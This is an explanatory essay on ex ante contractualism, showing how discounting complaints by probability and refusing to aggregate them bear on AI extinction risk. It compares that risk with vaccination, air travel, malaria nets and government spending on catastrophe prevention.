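# Ex Ante Contractualism and the Individual Risk of AI Extinction

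## How ex ante contractualism weighs risks

Ex ante contractualism is a view in moral philosophy about when people may expose one another to risk. Its defenders judge a risky act by the objection each affected person could raise in advance, and they discount each objection according to how unlikely the harm is to that person. On this view, an activity can be permissible even though it will almost certainly kill someone, as long as each person's risk is small. Road traffic and commercial flying are the standard examples.

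Extinction caused by artificial intelligence (AI) does not fit that pattern because it would kill everyone, so each living person's risk of dying from it equals the probability that it happens. Whether this risk gives each person a strong objection to building dangerous AI depends on how contractualists measure objections and why they measure them that way.

### Scanlon's test

The theory goes back to the Harvard philosopher T. M. Scanlon, especially the book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Scanlon holds that acting wrongly means acting in a way one could not justify to other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* quotes Scanlon's wording, on which an act is wrong if it violates "principles for the general regulation of behaviour that no one could reasonably reject".

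Almost any principle burdens someone, so having something to lose is not enough to make a rejection reasonable. Under what Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, calls the Greater Burden Principle, you cannot reasonably reject a principle because of the burden it puts on you if every alternative would burden someone else much more. To apply this rule, we identify the most serious objection anyone has to each available option and choose the option whose most serious objection is the mildest. Philosophers call these objections complaints, and a complaint's strength depends on what the person stands to lose relative to some alternative.

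Scanlon admits only personal reasons as complaints. People may object on account of what a principle does to them, which includes treating them unfairly or with disrespect as well as making them worse off. They may not object on behalf of a group, and they may not appeal to the value of things in themselves. Parfit quotes Scanlon's statement that "impersonal values are not themselves grounds for reasonable rejection". So the end of human history, considered simply as a bad thing to happen, gives no one a complaint. (Scanlon does not conclude that such things are morally unimportant. Contractualism covers only what people owe to one another, and Scanlon accepts that there is more to morality than that.)

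The ban on group objections leads to the theory's best-known feature, pairwise comparison. Contractualists weigh one person's complaint against another's and never add up the complaints of different people. Scanlon illustrates this with a case now called Transmitter Room. Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm at a television station, crushing his hand and giving him agonising shocks, though waiting will not make the injury worse. To free him, rescuers would have to shut down the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left and a huge audience. Scanlon says they should free Jones now, however many people are watching. Each viewer would miss only fifteen minutes of football, a far weaker complaint than Jones's, and the viewers may not combine their complaints. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, argues against adding complaints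 up because millions of small annoyances would then apparently outweigh one man's agony. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, granted half-jokingly that some Harvard philosophers might free Jones at once, but thought the case failed as an appeal to common moral conviction.

Pairwise comparison looks worse when the many have as much at stake as the one. If a lifeguard can reach only one of two rocks, with five swimmers about to drown on one and a single swimmer on the other, all six have the same complaint against being left. Comparing their complaints one by one gives the lifeguard no reason to choose the five, so tossing a coin starts to seem right. Some contractualists accept the coin toss, while others look for a way to let the extra people make a difference without adding complaints together. A third response, limited aggregation, allows adding complaints only when each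 is serious enough compared with the strongest one on the other side, so the drowning swimmers' complaints can be added together but the football viewers' still cannot.

### Why risk is a problem for the theory

Transmitter Room involves no uncertainty. Jones is in pain, and the viewers will miss part of the match if he is rescued. Most harmful conduct, however, exposes a great many people to a chance of harm that is usually small.

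Bob lives in a big city and benefits greatly from cars, both his own and other people's. A driver who has done nothing wrong kills him while he is walking his dog. In hindsight, Bob would have been better off in a city without cars, and his loss is far worse than the inconvenience a driving ban would have caused any other individual. If contractualists count his complaint at full strength, driving is wrong. This follows even if nobody knew beforehand that Bob would be the victim, because in a city of millions someone was going to be killed this way sooner or later.

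Contractualists who measure complaints this way, by the harms people would suffer in the possible outcomes, hold the *ex post* version of the theory, as Scanlon did in 1998. Endörfer (2025) gives a numerical example in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*. Ten million people live under flight paths and never fly, and each has a one-in-a-million chance over a lifetime of being seriously injured by falling aircraft parts. About ten of them will be injured. Each of those ten has a far stronger complaint than any one passenger's interest in flying, so the *ex post* version requires air travel to stop.

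The legal scholar Barbara Fried, in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, turned this into a general objection. If people can veto any principle under which they turn out to be gravely harmed, then somebody can veto virtually every principle, including those that would replace the vetoed ones. Fried calls the result "moral gridlock", a phrase from the philosopher John Broome. Scanlon had seen this difficulty and tried to limit it. He allowed new television towers to be built with adequate precautions, even though workers will probably suffer injuries as bad as Jones's while building them. Fried doubts that Scanlon is entitled to this because, as far as she can see, the only difference between the tower workers and Jones is that we already know about Jones. Yet in real life no harm is certain beforehand (even a loaded gun can misfire), and the same policy can look risky or deadly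 depending on how it is described. A flu vaccine that kills one recipient in a million carries a tiny risk for each person who takes it, but will kill about ten people if ten million take it.

The obvious repair is to have people judge principles before they know how things will turn out for them. Fried thinks this also concedes too much to utilitarianism. When an activity's risks and benefits are spread evenly, the principle that gives each person the best prospects is roughly the one that produces the greatest total benefit, so contractualism and utilitarianism reach much the same decisions for different reasons. Fried concedes that the two theories support different decisions when some people are known to face worse odds than others, but considers such cases exceptional, at least for bodily harm.

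### Discounting the complaint

Several contractualists have accepted the ex ante view and deny that this means giving up contractualism. One of them, Aaron James, objected that under the ex post view "complaints of death will always carry the day" (quoted in Endörfer). Johann Frick gives the most developed defence in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015). Scanlon has since adopted the ex ante view too, and credits an earlier version of Frick's article.

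On the ex ante view, a person's complaint against option A, when B is the alternative, is the difference in that person's expected wellbeing:

*complaint against A = expected wellbeing under B − expected wellbeing under A*

A person's expected wellbeing is the sum of how well they would fare in each possible outcome, multiplied by the probability of that outcome. The sum is taken within one life, never across lives. If the options differ only in that A carries a probability *p* of some loss *L*, the complaint against A has strength *p* × *L*. Under this probability discount, a complaint against a one-in-a-thousand risk of death is one-thousandth as strong as a complaint against certain death.

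Frick argues for ex ante contractualism with his Mass Vaccination case. In it, a virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them, and we can produce only one kind of vaccine.

- Vaccine 1 saves every child, but leaves each of them with one leg paralysed for life.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of coming through unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, each child's fate being independent of the others'.
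- Vaccine 3 leaves 999,000 children unharmed and does nothing for the other 1,000, whom doctors can already name because of a known genetic peculiarity.

Frick presents these as two separate choices, with Vaccine 1 available in both. Vaccine 2 is expected to cause about 1,000 deaths, and the chance that it kills nobody is less than 1 in 10^400. An ex post contractualist must reject it in favour of Vaccine 1, since some child will die and death is worse than a paralysed leg. Frick finds this conclusion unbelievable, and the argument against it starts by considering a single child.

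Suppose that only one child, Ann, is sick, and that we want only what is best for her. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018), which rejects Frick's conclusion, assigns a value of 10 to a life in full health for Ann, 8 to life with a paralysed leg, and 0 to death. Vaccine 1, which is certain to leave her alive with a paralysed leg, is then worth 8 to her. Vaccine 2, which gives her a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, is worth 9.99, so we should give her Vaccine 2. If 999,999 other children are also sick and face the same odds, Vaccine 2 is the better choice for each of them too, and using it for everyone is just these million decisions taken together. If we refused, we would be choosing the worse option for every child in order to justify ourselves to each. If we use Vaccine 2 and a child dies, we can still truthfully say that we did what was best for that child as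 far as anyone could know. We could say nothing comparable to anyone if we chose Vaccine 1.

The same reasoning does not rescue Vaccine 3, although it kills the same number. The doomed children gain nothing from it, and no one can tell them that it was a good bet for them. Frick's way of marking the difference is that with Vaccine 2 we know that someone will die, while with Vaccine 3 there is someone of whom we know that he or she will die. Applied to Rüger's scale, the formula gives these complaints:

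| Choice | Strongest complaint against the first | Strongest complaint against the second | Ex ante verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 or 2 | 1.99 (every child) | none | Vaccine 2 |
| Vaccine 1 or 3 | 2 (a child who is not doomed) | 8 (a doomed child) | Vaccine 1 |
| Vaccine 2 or 3 | 0.01 (a child who is not doomed) | 9.99 (a doomed child) | Vaccine 2 |

This partly answers Fried. A utilitarian who counts only totals has no reason to prefer Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 3, since the expected deaths are equal, and would choose Vaccine 3 over Vaccine 1. The ex ante contractualist prefers both Vaccine 1 and Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 3. But Fried's point still holds where everyone faces the same odds, and the risk of AI extinction is spread about as evenly as a risk of death can be.

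Much also depends on the wellbeing scale. With Rüger's illustrative figures, Vaccine 2 remains the better bet for each child until its failure rate reaches one in five, which would mean 200,000 expected deaths to spare a million children a paralysed leg. If the leg is worth a hundredth of a life instead of a fifth, the limit falls to one in a hundred, or 10,000 expected deaths. Frick's argument on its own sets no other limit on the number of expected deaths.

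Mass Vaccination is also an easy case in one respect, because Vaccine 2 gives every child better prospects than Vaccine 1. Often an activity improves some people's prospects and worsens others'. Jeb, an Amish farmer who appears in several of these papers, lives under a flight path and wants nothing to do with aeroplanes, so no one can tell him that flying was a good bet for him. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry suggests that his objection seems reasonable even in advance. Endörfer replies on the ex ante contractualist's behalf that a very remote risk of injury is a small burden, and that giving up air travel altogether would be a larger one for a would-be passenger. The formula favours Endörfer's reading, since Jeb has a complaint but it loses the pairwise comparison. This justification is weaker than the one available to Ann, and anyone who defends a risky technology on contractualist grounds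 needs to be clear which one they are offering.

Critics of the ex ante view have mostly objected to how it treats victims whose identities we don't know. In a case that Suikkanen takes from Sophia Reibetanz Moreau, a hundred labourers are about to work a field that contains one unexploded mine. You could remove it, but you would catch pneumonia. If you leave it, one labourer will certainly suffer an injury ten times as bad as your pneumonia. Each labourer has only a 1% chance of being the one injured, so on the ex ante view each has a complaint a tenth the size of yours. The view therefore permits you to leave the mine, though most people think you should remove it.

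In Rüger's example, a villain holds twenty-six hostages in glass boxes and will either shoot one of them dead or disfigure the other twenty-five, who would then live at 9.5 on the ten-point scale. You decide which. If you can see who would be shot, contractualists of every kind agree that you should save that person's life. If the boxes are opaque, so that neither you nor the hostages know who is where, each hostage's prospects are slightly better if the villain kills (about 9.62 against 9.52), so ex ante contractualism favors the killing. Rüger does not see why making the boxes opaque should turn the wrong choice into the right one.

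Scanlon's early worry was that a rule drafting a few randomly chosen people into dangerous medical experiments might improve everyone's prospects when it is adopted. Frick answers with a decomposition test, which breaks a policy into its successive steps and requires each to be justifiable when it is taken. The test does not protect the labourer or the hostage, because no one learns who the victim is until after the choice is made. Defenders of the ex ante view probably have to accept those unwelcome verdicts.

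### Three ways of ignoring a small risk

People often say that ex ante contractualists ignore small risks, which can mean three different things. Arguments about extinction go wrong when they confuse these meanings. Suppose an activity gives each of 100 million people a one-in-a-million chance of dying, so we should expect about 100 deaths.

Discounting in proportion to probability gives each person a complaint one-millionth as strong as a complaint against certain death. Steuwer says that a one-in-forty-million chance of dying, comparable to the risks people accept when they cross a road or cook with gas, gives rise to a "rather trivial moral complaint". Even a complaint this weak is above zero, so it is enough to make the activity wrong if the activity benefits nobody.

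Contractualists discount each person's complaint by its probability and, as a separate step, refuse to add small complaints together. A utilitarian discounts each person's risk in the same way but then multiplies by 100 million, which gives the total the weight of 100 deaths. The refusal to add does not depend on probability, since the football viewers' loss is certain and still does not add up to anything that could compete with Jones's. The 100 deaths are left out of the comparison only when someone both discounts the individual risks and refuses to add them.

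A cutoff is more drastic. Below some probability, often called a *de minimis* threshold, the risk counts for nothing, and even a pointless one-in-a-million risk of death becomes unobjectionable. The complaint formula does not imply a cutoff, so a contractualist who wants one needs a further argument. Endörfer proposes one for the ex post view, where it keeps remote possibilities of harm from ruling out every action. On this proposal, harm counts at full strength once it is foreseeable. Endörfer equates foreseeability with each of *n* people running a risk of roughly 1/*n*, and also with a probability near one that at least one person suffers the harm. These conditions are not quite equivalent. Steuwer calculates that if forty million people independently run a one-in-forty-million risk of death, the chance that anyone dies is about 63%. The gap is wider for a risk that strikes everyone or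 no one. A 1% chance that all of humanity dies gives each person a risk far above 1/*n*, but the probability that anyone is harmed is still only 1%.

### AI extinction, and two questions about it

AI extinction means the death of every human being as a result of what AI systems do or what people do with them. It differs from an AI takeover, in which AI systems permanently gain control over the world. A takeover might end in extinction, but it might also leave most people alive, in conditions anywhere from comfortable to dreadful. Extinction could also happen without a takeover, for instance if people used AI to design a pathogen that nobody survived. The difference affects the strength of complaints, because everyone loses their life in an extinction, whereas what a person loses in a takeover depends on how it goes. An estimate of the probability of takeover therefore can't be used as the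 probability of extinction. Suppose the chance of extinction over the next 25 years is 0.1%, 1% or 10% (sample values, not estimates). Each child runs a 0.1% risk with Vaccine 2. On Rüger's scale, where a whole life is worth 10, the complaints come to 0.01, 0.1 and 1, compared with 2 for the certain loss of the use of a leg. Philosophers usually call a risk concentrated when it falls on a particular few. *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* (Zameska 2025), for example, contrasts a concentrated risk to one specific person with a trivial risk dispersed over a large population. Extinction exposes every person in the population to the full risk at the same time.

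A risk like this raises two moral questions. The first is whether anyone may impose it. A company that trains a dangerous system raises everyone's risk of death, and a contractualist compares each person's complaint about this with the complaints of those who would lose out if the company stopped. The second question, which concerns duties of aid, is how much people owe one another to reduce the risk, whatever its source. Scanlon's Rescue Principle requires us to prevent something very bad from happening to someone if we can do so at a slight or even moderate sacrifice, and when money is short, claims to protection compete with other people's claims to aid.

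In public health ethics, Frick's chapter *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS* examines whether a health system may favour treating identified patients when spending on prevention would save more lives. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, finds a tension between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. John argues that ex ante contractualism matches common intuitions in many, though perhaps not all, such cases.

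The same 1% risk can give quite different answers to the two questions. If a company would impose the full 1%, each person's complaint is a hundredth as strong as a complaint against certain death, and it is weighed against whatever some individual would lose by going without the technology. Now suppose the 1% risk already exists and a government programme could reduce it to 0.9%. Each person's claim to the programme is a thousandth as strong as a claim to be saved from certain death. If the same money could cure a patient who will otherwise die, the patient's claim is a thousand times stronger than anyone else's, so pairwise comparison favours the patient. Someone can therefore consistently hold that no one may impose a 1% risk of extinction and that governments owe their citizens rather little spending to reduce one. Regulation doesn't fit neatly into either case, because a government that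 bans a dangerous project reduces everyone's risk by stopping someone else from imposing it. Most of the burden then falls on the developers and on those who would have benefited, rather than on a patient who could have been cured with the same money.

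## The case that AI extinction risk gives everyone a strong complaint

Ex ante contractualists can usually permit deadly activities because large populations dilute the risk. If an activity kills *d* people at random out of a population of *N*, each person's risk is *d*/*N*. Ten deaths a year in a town of a thousand give every resident a 1% annual chance of dying, which is a strong reason to object. The same number of deaths among ten million people gives each person a one-in-a-million chance, which is barely a reason to object. Even if an activity is certain to kill one random person among the world's 8.2 billion, nobody has a significant complaint.

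Extinction offers no such dilution. The number of deaths is now *N* as well, so the population cancels out and each person's risk is simply the probability that extinction happens. That would be equally true in a world of eight thousand people or eighty billion. The refusal to add complaints together takes nothing away from someone facing extinction, who can point to the whole probability without borrowing from anyone else. (What does the work here is the size of each person's risk. A lottery certain to kill 82 million random people would also give everyone a 1% risk, and whether dying together adds any weight is a separate question.)

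No published paper seems to make this case in full as a contractualist argument about AI. The version here combines work by philosophers, economists and AI researchers, most of whom aren't contractualists.

### What the risk costs one person

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) estimates that people worldwide have roughly 40 years left to live on average. He subtracts a median age of a little over 30 from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounds. Forty years is about 1.26 billion seconds. For someone with 40 years left, the death of one person chosen at random from the world population therefore means an expected loss of about 0.15 seconds of life. A 1% risk of extinction means an expected loss of 146 days, which is 82 million times as much.

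The 146 days is an average, used only to compare one gamble with another. The person would lose either all 40 years or nothing. The figure also assumes that the whole risk falls today. If the risk is spread evenly over the next 25 years, extinction would come, on average, after this person had lived 12.5 of their 40 years. They would then lose 27.5 years, and 1% of that is about 100 days.

Forecasters disagree too much about AI for a single probability to be enough, so from here on this report uses the three earlier sample values as reference points.

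| Extinction risk over 25 years | Annual rate | Expected loss if the whole risk falls today | Expected loss if the risk is spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 4 in 100,000 | 15 days | 10 days |
| 1% | about 4 in 10,000 | 146 days | 100 days |
| 10% | about 4 in 1,000 | 4 years | 2 years 9 months |

The annual rate is the constant yearly risk that would produce the total risk over 25 years. For a total probability *p*, it equals 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/25), or about *p*/25 when *p* is small. The actual risk might well be concentrated in a few years, with the yearly risk far higher in those years and close to zero in the others.

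### Against a modest benefit

Suppose that delaying an AI project by five years would remove a 1% risk of extinction. Tom would miss out on better software, which he values at $1,000 a year, or $5,000 over the delay. The risk of death can also be valued in dollars. In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the roughly $10 million at which US policymakers value a life. At that rate, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's GDP per head. The complaint against going ahead is then twenty times as strong as Tom's complaint against the delay.

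Even if a hundred million people were in Tom's position, a contractualist could not add up their $5,000 losses, just as the football viewers in Transmitter Room could not pool their fifteen minutes. The pairwise method usually favors those who want to run a diffuse risk, but here it works against them. Everyone can object to the full risk of extinction, and each user can cite only their own share of AI's benefits in reply.

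Even this comparison overstates Tom's complaint against the delay, because he faces the 1% risk himself. The delay costs him $5,000 but spares him a risk that he would pay $100,000 to avoid, so he has no complaint. Air travel was harder to judge because the passengers got the benefit while Jeb, the farmer under the flight path, got only the risk. With AI, the people who benefit also face the risk of extinction. If nobody had more at stake in AI than Tom does, everyone would be better off with the delay.

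I think this is the most powerful part of the case, but it has limits.

At 0.1% the complaint is worth $10,000, only twice Tom's loss, and below 0.05% Tom would do better without the delay. The comparison also doesn't cover people with a great deal to gain. For a patient with one year to live, a 1% risk of extinction shortens life expectancy by less than four days, while a cure that AI brought forward might add decades. Bostrom holds that nearly everyone is in a similar position, since we will all die anyway.

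The closest published comparison to this one is by the mathematician Olle Häggström. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he imagines you in a taxi with your two closest family members as a bridge begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would rightly refuse. A passenger with 40 years left to live would lose 146 days of life in expectation to save five minutes, a ratio of about 42,000 to one.

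Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. He lists three differences: nobody knows the probability of catastrophe in the AI case, far more is at stake on both sides, and the driver at least asks permission. Häggström thinks all three make Altman's duty of restraint stronger than the driver's. A contractualist can't accept all of this, because the eight billion lives at stake don't make any one person's complaint stronger than a passenger's, and a useful AI model is probably worth more than five minutes to the person using it. Risk and benefit are therefore closer to balanced in the AI case than in the taxi case, but a user would still have to value the model as much as 146 extra days of life for the benefit to match the risk.

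The gap between the two ways of reasoning becomes very wide at low probabilities. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means 8,000 expected deaths, and he gives that number serious weight without treating it as decisive. For a person with 40 years left, the same risk shortens life expectancy by 21 minutes.

Häggström also asks whether AI companies need everyone's informed consent, and concludes that giving each person a veto would in effect prohibit any project that affects many people. Häggström's later essay *Full speed ahead!* instead proposes requiring consent from a solid majority of the world's population. Contractualists avoid the veto problem because they require a reasonable objection, and a person can refuse without having one. For them, a majority vote would not be enough to justify the risk to a person with a stronger complaint than anyone in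 the majority.

Some critics of the AI companies make the complaint in plainer language. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Fortune (2026) that governments are failing in their duty if they let private firms "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". There is also a legal version of the complaint. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers AI's existential threat under the right to life in international human rights law, which belongs to individuals, much as complaints do.

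### Spending to reduce the risk

Governments could also spend money to make catastrophe less likely, whoever is causing the danger. Longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, often defend such spending by citing the vast number of people who might otherwise never live. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use a calculation for the United States to argue that the interests of people alive today are enough to justify it.

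1. They take the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give at least a 17% chance of a global catastrophe, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant.
2. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a world population below 9 billion. An American's chance of dying in one over the next decade is then about 1%, some ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.
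3. They propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over the decade, and expect it to cut the probability of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
4. They multiply this by 330 million Americans to get 181,500 lives saved in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years.

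About $517 billion of the benefit goes to Americans already alive, which is still more than the cost. Shulman and Thornley think a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. If they also use a higher value per life and a lower discount rate, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

These numbers deserve some caution as evidence about AI. Ord's 10% covers any permanent destruction of humanity's potential, which might include an AI takeover that left most people alive, so it probably overstates the risk of death. Most of the $400 billion would be spent on preventing pandemics, with at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. Shulman and Thornley do not derive the 0.1-point reduction from evidence about each measure, but call it a low bar and say that a full defence would need more space.

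A contractualist can follow the calculation as far as the 0.055-percentage-point fall in one American's risk, but must stop before multiplying it by 330 million. Multiplying adds many people's small claims together and treats them as a single claim worth 181,500 lives.

Much of the conclusion still holds without that step. Divided equally, the $646 billion benefit comes to about $1,960 per American and the $400 billion cost to about $1,210. If everyone paid the same, the average American would gain more than they paid, even on the smaller figure for people alive today (about $1,570). Shulman and Thornley come close to saying this when they remark that entirely self-interested Americans have reason to want the spending. This depends on equal payments, though. A taxpayer who had to contribute $20,000 would get no more protection than anyone else, and a contractualist would need to ask how heavy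 that burden was, which depends largely on the taxpayer's wealth.

Jones avoids the multiplication by modelling one representative person who decides, selfishly, how much income to give up for a lower risk of extinction, and who puts no value on future generations. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% over ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP each year. If the initial risk is half as large, the best choice is 8.3%. Spending little or nothing is best mainly when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. The model pools everyone's contributions, but a contractualist has no objection to this because pooling money does not add up complaints. However, the representative person is not unusually poor, old or ill, so the model leaves out the people whose complaints against the spending would be strongest. The $100,000 figure is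 also a long extrapolation. According to Shulman and Thornley, agencies often work from what people will pay to avoid a risk of around 1 in 10,000, a hundred times smaller than 1%.

The economist Judith Chevalier (2025) raises a different doubt in *Existential AI risk*, pointing out that Jones has to assume that the cost of extinction equals the total cost of the individual deaths. That assumption need not trouble a contractualist, who doesn't add up costs across people. Chevalier also estimates that US spending on asteroid defence implies a value of only about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of Jones's benchmark. People may therefore care less about extinction than the total value of the lives lost would imply, but Chevalier also mentions that the public may find low probabilities hard to judge and that countries may leave the spending to one another.

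The case for spending on AI risk is weakest when the same money could save people who are already in serious danger. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* argues that contractualists should favour charities such as the Against Malaria Foundation, but it concedes that work on AI would come first if extinction were probable enough and the work could reduce that probability by enough.

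## The case that preventing extinction still ranks low

Everyone can have a reason to want protection from a danger without anyone having a strong claim to it, because the same money could often help people in much worse trouble. Some philosophers conclude that contractualists should give preventing extinction low priority among good causes. This conclusion is about whom to help, so even if it is right, it does not permit companies to create the risk.

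### Curran's argument

Emma Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* starts with a case called Chancy Treatment. A hundred million people each have a 0.005% chance of developing a fatal disease, and a cheap pill would reduce that chance to zero. Arthur already has the disease, and an expensive treatment has a 99.999% chance of curing him. We can afford to treat the group or Arthur, but not both. The pill would save 5,000 people on average, and the treatment would save one.

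On the ex ante view, we should clearly treat Arthur. If we treat him, each member of the group misses out on a one-in-20,000 improvement in their chance of survival. If we don't, he loses almost all of his chance of survival. His complaint is about 20,000 times as strong as any of theirs, and they may not add their complaints together.

The ex post view seems more favorable to the group. If the risks are independent, we can be confident that about 5,000 people will die without the pill, whoever they turn out to be, and each of them would have a complaint about as strong as Arthur's. Many contractualists think we should save the greater number when complaints on both sides are equal, so they would hand out the pills.

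Curran then changes the case so that either everyone in the group falls ill or nobody does. The pill still saves 5,000 people on average, but there is now a 99.995% chance that nobody would have died without it and a 0.005% chance that a hundred million would have. Curran therefore counts a hundred million ex post complaints and discounts each one by 99.995%, so Arthur's complaint is still stronger on this view. Curran thinks asteroid strikes, supervolcanoes and rogue AI all have this all-or-nothing structure.

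The two views now agree because either everyone dies or no one does. "Whoever turns out to die" therefore means everyone, so each person's ex post complaint carries the same probability as their ex ante complaint.

This result depends on discounting ex post complaints, which not every contractualist does. Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, defends the discount with the example of a new flight path over a small island, where there is a slight chance that a plane will crash and kill an islander. If that possible death counted at full strength, no amount of convenience to passengers could justify the route, and contractualists would again have to ban air travel.

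Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, applies the argument to AI. A philanthropist can pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients, or can fund AI security research. A country of a hundred million people faces a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal AI catastrophe within their lifetimes, and the donation would halve that chance. On average the research saves 50 people, but each citizen gains only a one-in-two-million chance of survival. If the philanthropist funds the research, he can't tell the patients that he expects to save other people instead, because he is almost certain that it will save nobody.

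The journal article also answers contractualists who accept limited aggregation and might add the citizens' complaints together. Curran proposes a sacrifice test, under which your complaint can count against someone else's more serious one only if you would be permitted to let them suffer their loss to avoid your own. Suppose Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a fairly dangerous road, and there is a very small chance that a car will kill him if he crosses. Most of us think he has to cross. A tiny risk of death therefore fails the test when someone else is very likely to die, however many people face that tiny risk.

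We could avoid this by applying the test before discounting. The citizens and the patients all stand to lose their lives, so their complaints could be weighed against each other. We could then add up the citizens' hundred million complaints and discount the total, giving 50 deaths against the patients' ten. Curran replies that the same procedure would rule out the flight path, because the passengers' inconvenience would be irrelevant next to the islander's undiscounted death.

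Curran argues against longtermism, as does Heikkinen (2022) in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*. But the AI example still holds if all the citizens are alive today.

### Malaria nets

Bob Fischer and an anonymous collaborator reach a similar conclusion in the Rethink Priorities essay, which compares preventing extinction with giving people insecticide-treated bednets. They argue that a small chance of death should be treated like the viewers' small loss in Transmitter Room. Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, while 200 other people each have a 1% chance, and you can remove either her risk or all of theirs. On average half a death is at stake for Amy and two deaths for the others, but her complaint is fifty times as strong as any of theirs, so you should probably help her. (They don't insist on this when the gap is small. A thousand people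 with a 49% chance of dying could outweigh one person with a 50% chance.)

The last step is the factual claim that a donation for nets reduces some people's risk of death by much more than a donation for preventing extinction reduces anyone's. Fischer and his collaborator use the common assumption that efforts to prevent extinction might lower the risk by one basis point, or one in 10,000. For a person with 40 years left, that adds about a day and a half of life expectancy. They also consider people who don't exist yet, whose claims are weaker still because any particular one of them will probably never be born.

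They concede that AI work "clearly beats global poverty work" if the risk and the reduction are both large enough. But they say extinction has to be likely soon enough to threaten people who are alive now, and a one-in-10,000 reduction would still be a small benefit to each of them. They also point to massive disagreement about the probability of AI extinction in the next several decades, with many estimates quite low. They doubt that most people's views about the risk and our ability to reduce it would put AI work ahead.

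We can check the comparison with recent figures. In May 2026 GiveWell, which evaluates charities and directs donations to them, approved $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. According to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), this will pay for about 46 million nets that nobody would otherwise have distributed, at about $6 each, and will avert about 67,000 deaths. A planning document for the grant assumes that 31 million nets protect 55 million people. At that ratio, sleeping under one of the extra nets reduces the average person's risk of death by about 8 in 10,000, which is eight times the assumed benefit of extinction work.

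Young children gain much more. Without nets, about 0.88% of the country's under-fives would die of malaria each year. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* estimates that a year of effective protection cuts a child's risk of dying from malaria by 24% to 56%, depending on the location. Nets there stay in good condition for about 18 months. Multiplying these figures together gives an increase of 32 to 74 in 10,000 in an otherwise unprotected child's chance of survival. A lower risk of extinction would also benefit the child, but far less than the net would.

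Even Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package does less than this for each person. They cautiously estimate that it lowers an American's risk of death by 5.5 in 10,000, though they think about 27 in 10,000 is more realistic.

But the result depends on how much money we treat as a single decision. Spending more on nets protects more children but does not give any one child more protection. Work on AI risk already covers everyone, so extra money, if it helps, increases what each person gains. A reader made this point in a comment on the Rethink Priorities essay, suggesting that a large enough budget might cut the risk of extinction by more than a percentage point. The reader also noted that someone with a weak immune system might gain far more from a net than others, perhaps as much as 15 percentage points. Fischer agreed that these were the probabilities that mattered, but was "pretty pessimistic"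 about reducing AI risk.

Contractualists who accept the argument may not buy nets either. Another reader imagined that Mary has a fatal disease and that curing her would cost $1 billion, or about $3 from each American. Nobody's complaint about losing $3 is nearly as strong as Mary's complaint about being left to die. Yet at the Congo grant's average cost of about $4,100 per death averted, the same money would save more than 240,000 lives. A net improves the average young child's chance of survival by at most about 0.7 percentage points, so Mary's claim is at least 135 times as strong as that child's. Even someone who gained 15 percentage points would have a much weaker claim. If the strength of individual claims is a good reason to prefer nets to AI safety, it is also a good reason to prefer curing Mary to buying nets. Fischer calls the problem "bad but not a dealbreaker". He treats contractualism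 as one moral view among several, and suggests that philanthropists use it only to choose among the options they already take seriously.

### The volcano above the city

Most people find the same reasoning much harder to accept when the danger is familiar. In a case Curran calls Natural Disaster, a volcano above a city has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing all ten million residents. An expensive engineering project would protect them. In another city, Donald will die of an illness unless he gets an expensive treatment, and the government can't afford both. The project would save 5,000 lives on average, but it would raise each resident's chance of survival by only one in 2,000, so both ex ante and ex post contractualism require treating Donald.

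Curran admits that this is "a hard bullet for the contractualist to bite" and offers two ways to avoid it that do not also allow for work on catastrophic risks.

The first is to judge whole programmes of protection instead of single projects. A particular volcano may never erupt, but a government that prepares many places for floods, earthquakes and eruptions can expect to save people sooner or later. On the ex post view, those people's complaints against abandoning the programme are barely discounted. Curran compares this to entering many lotteries, each with a small chance of saving 100,000 people.

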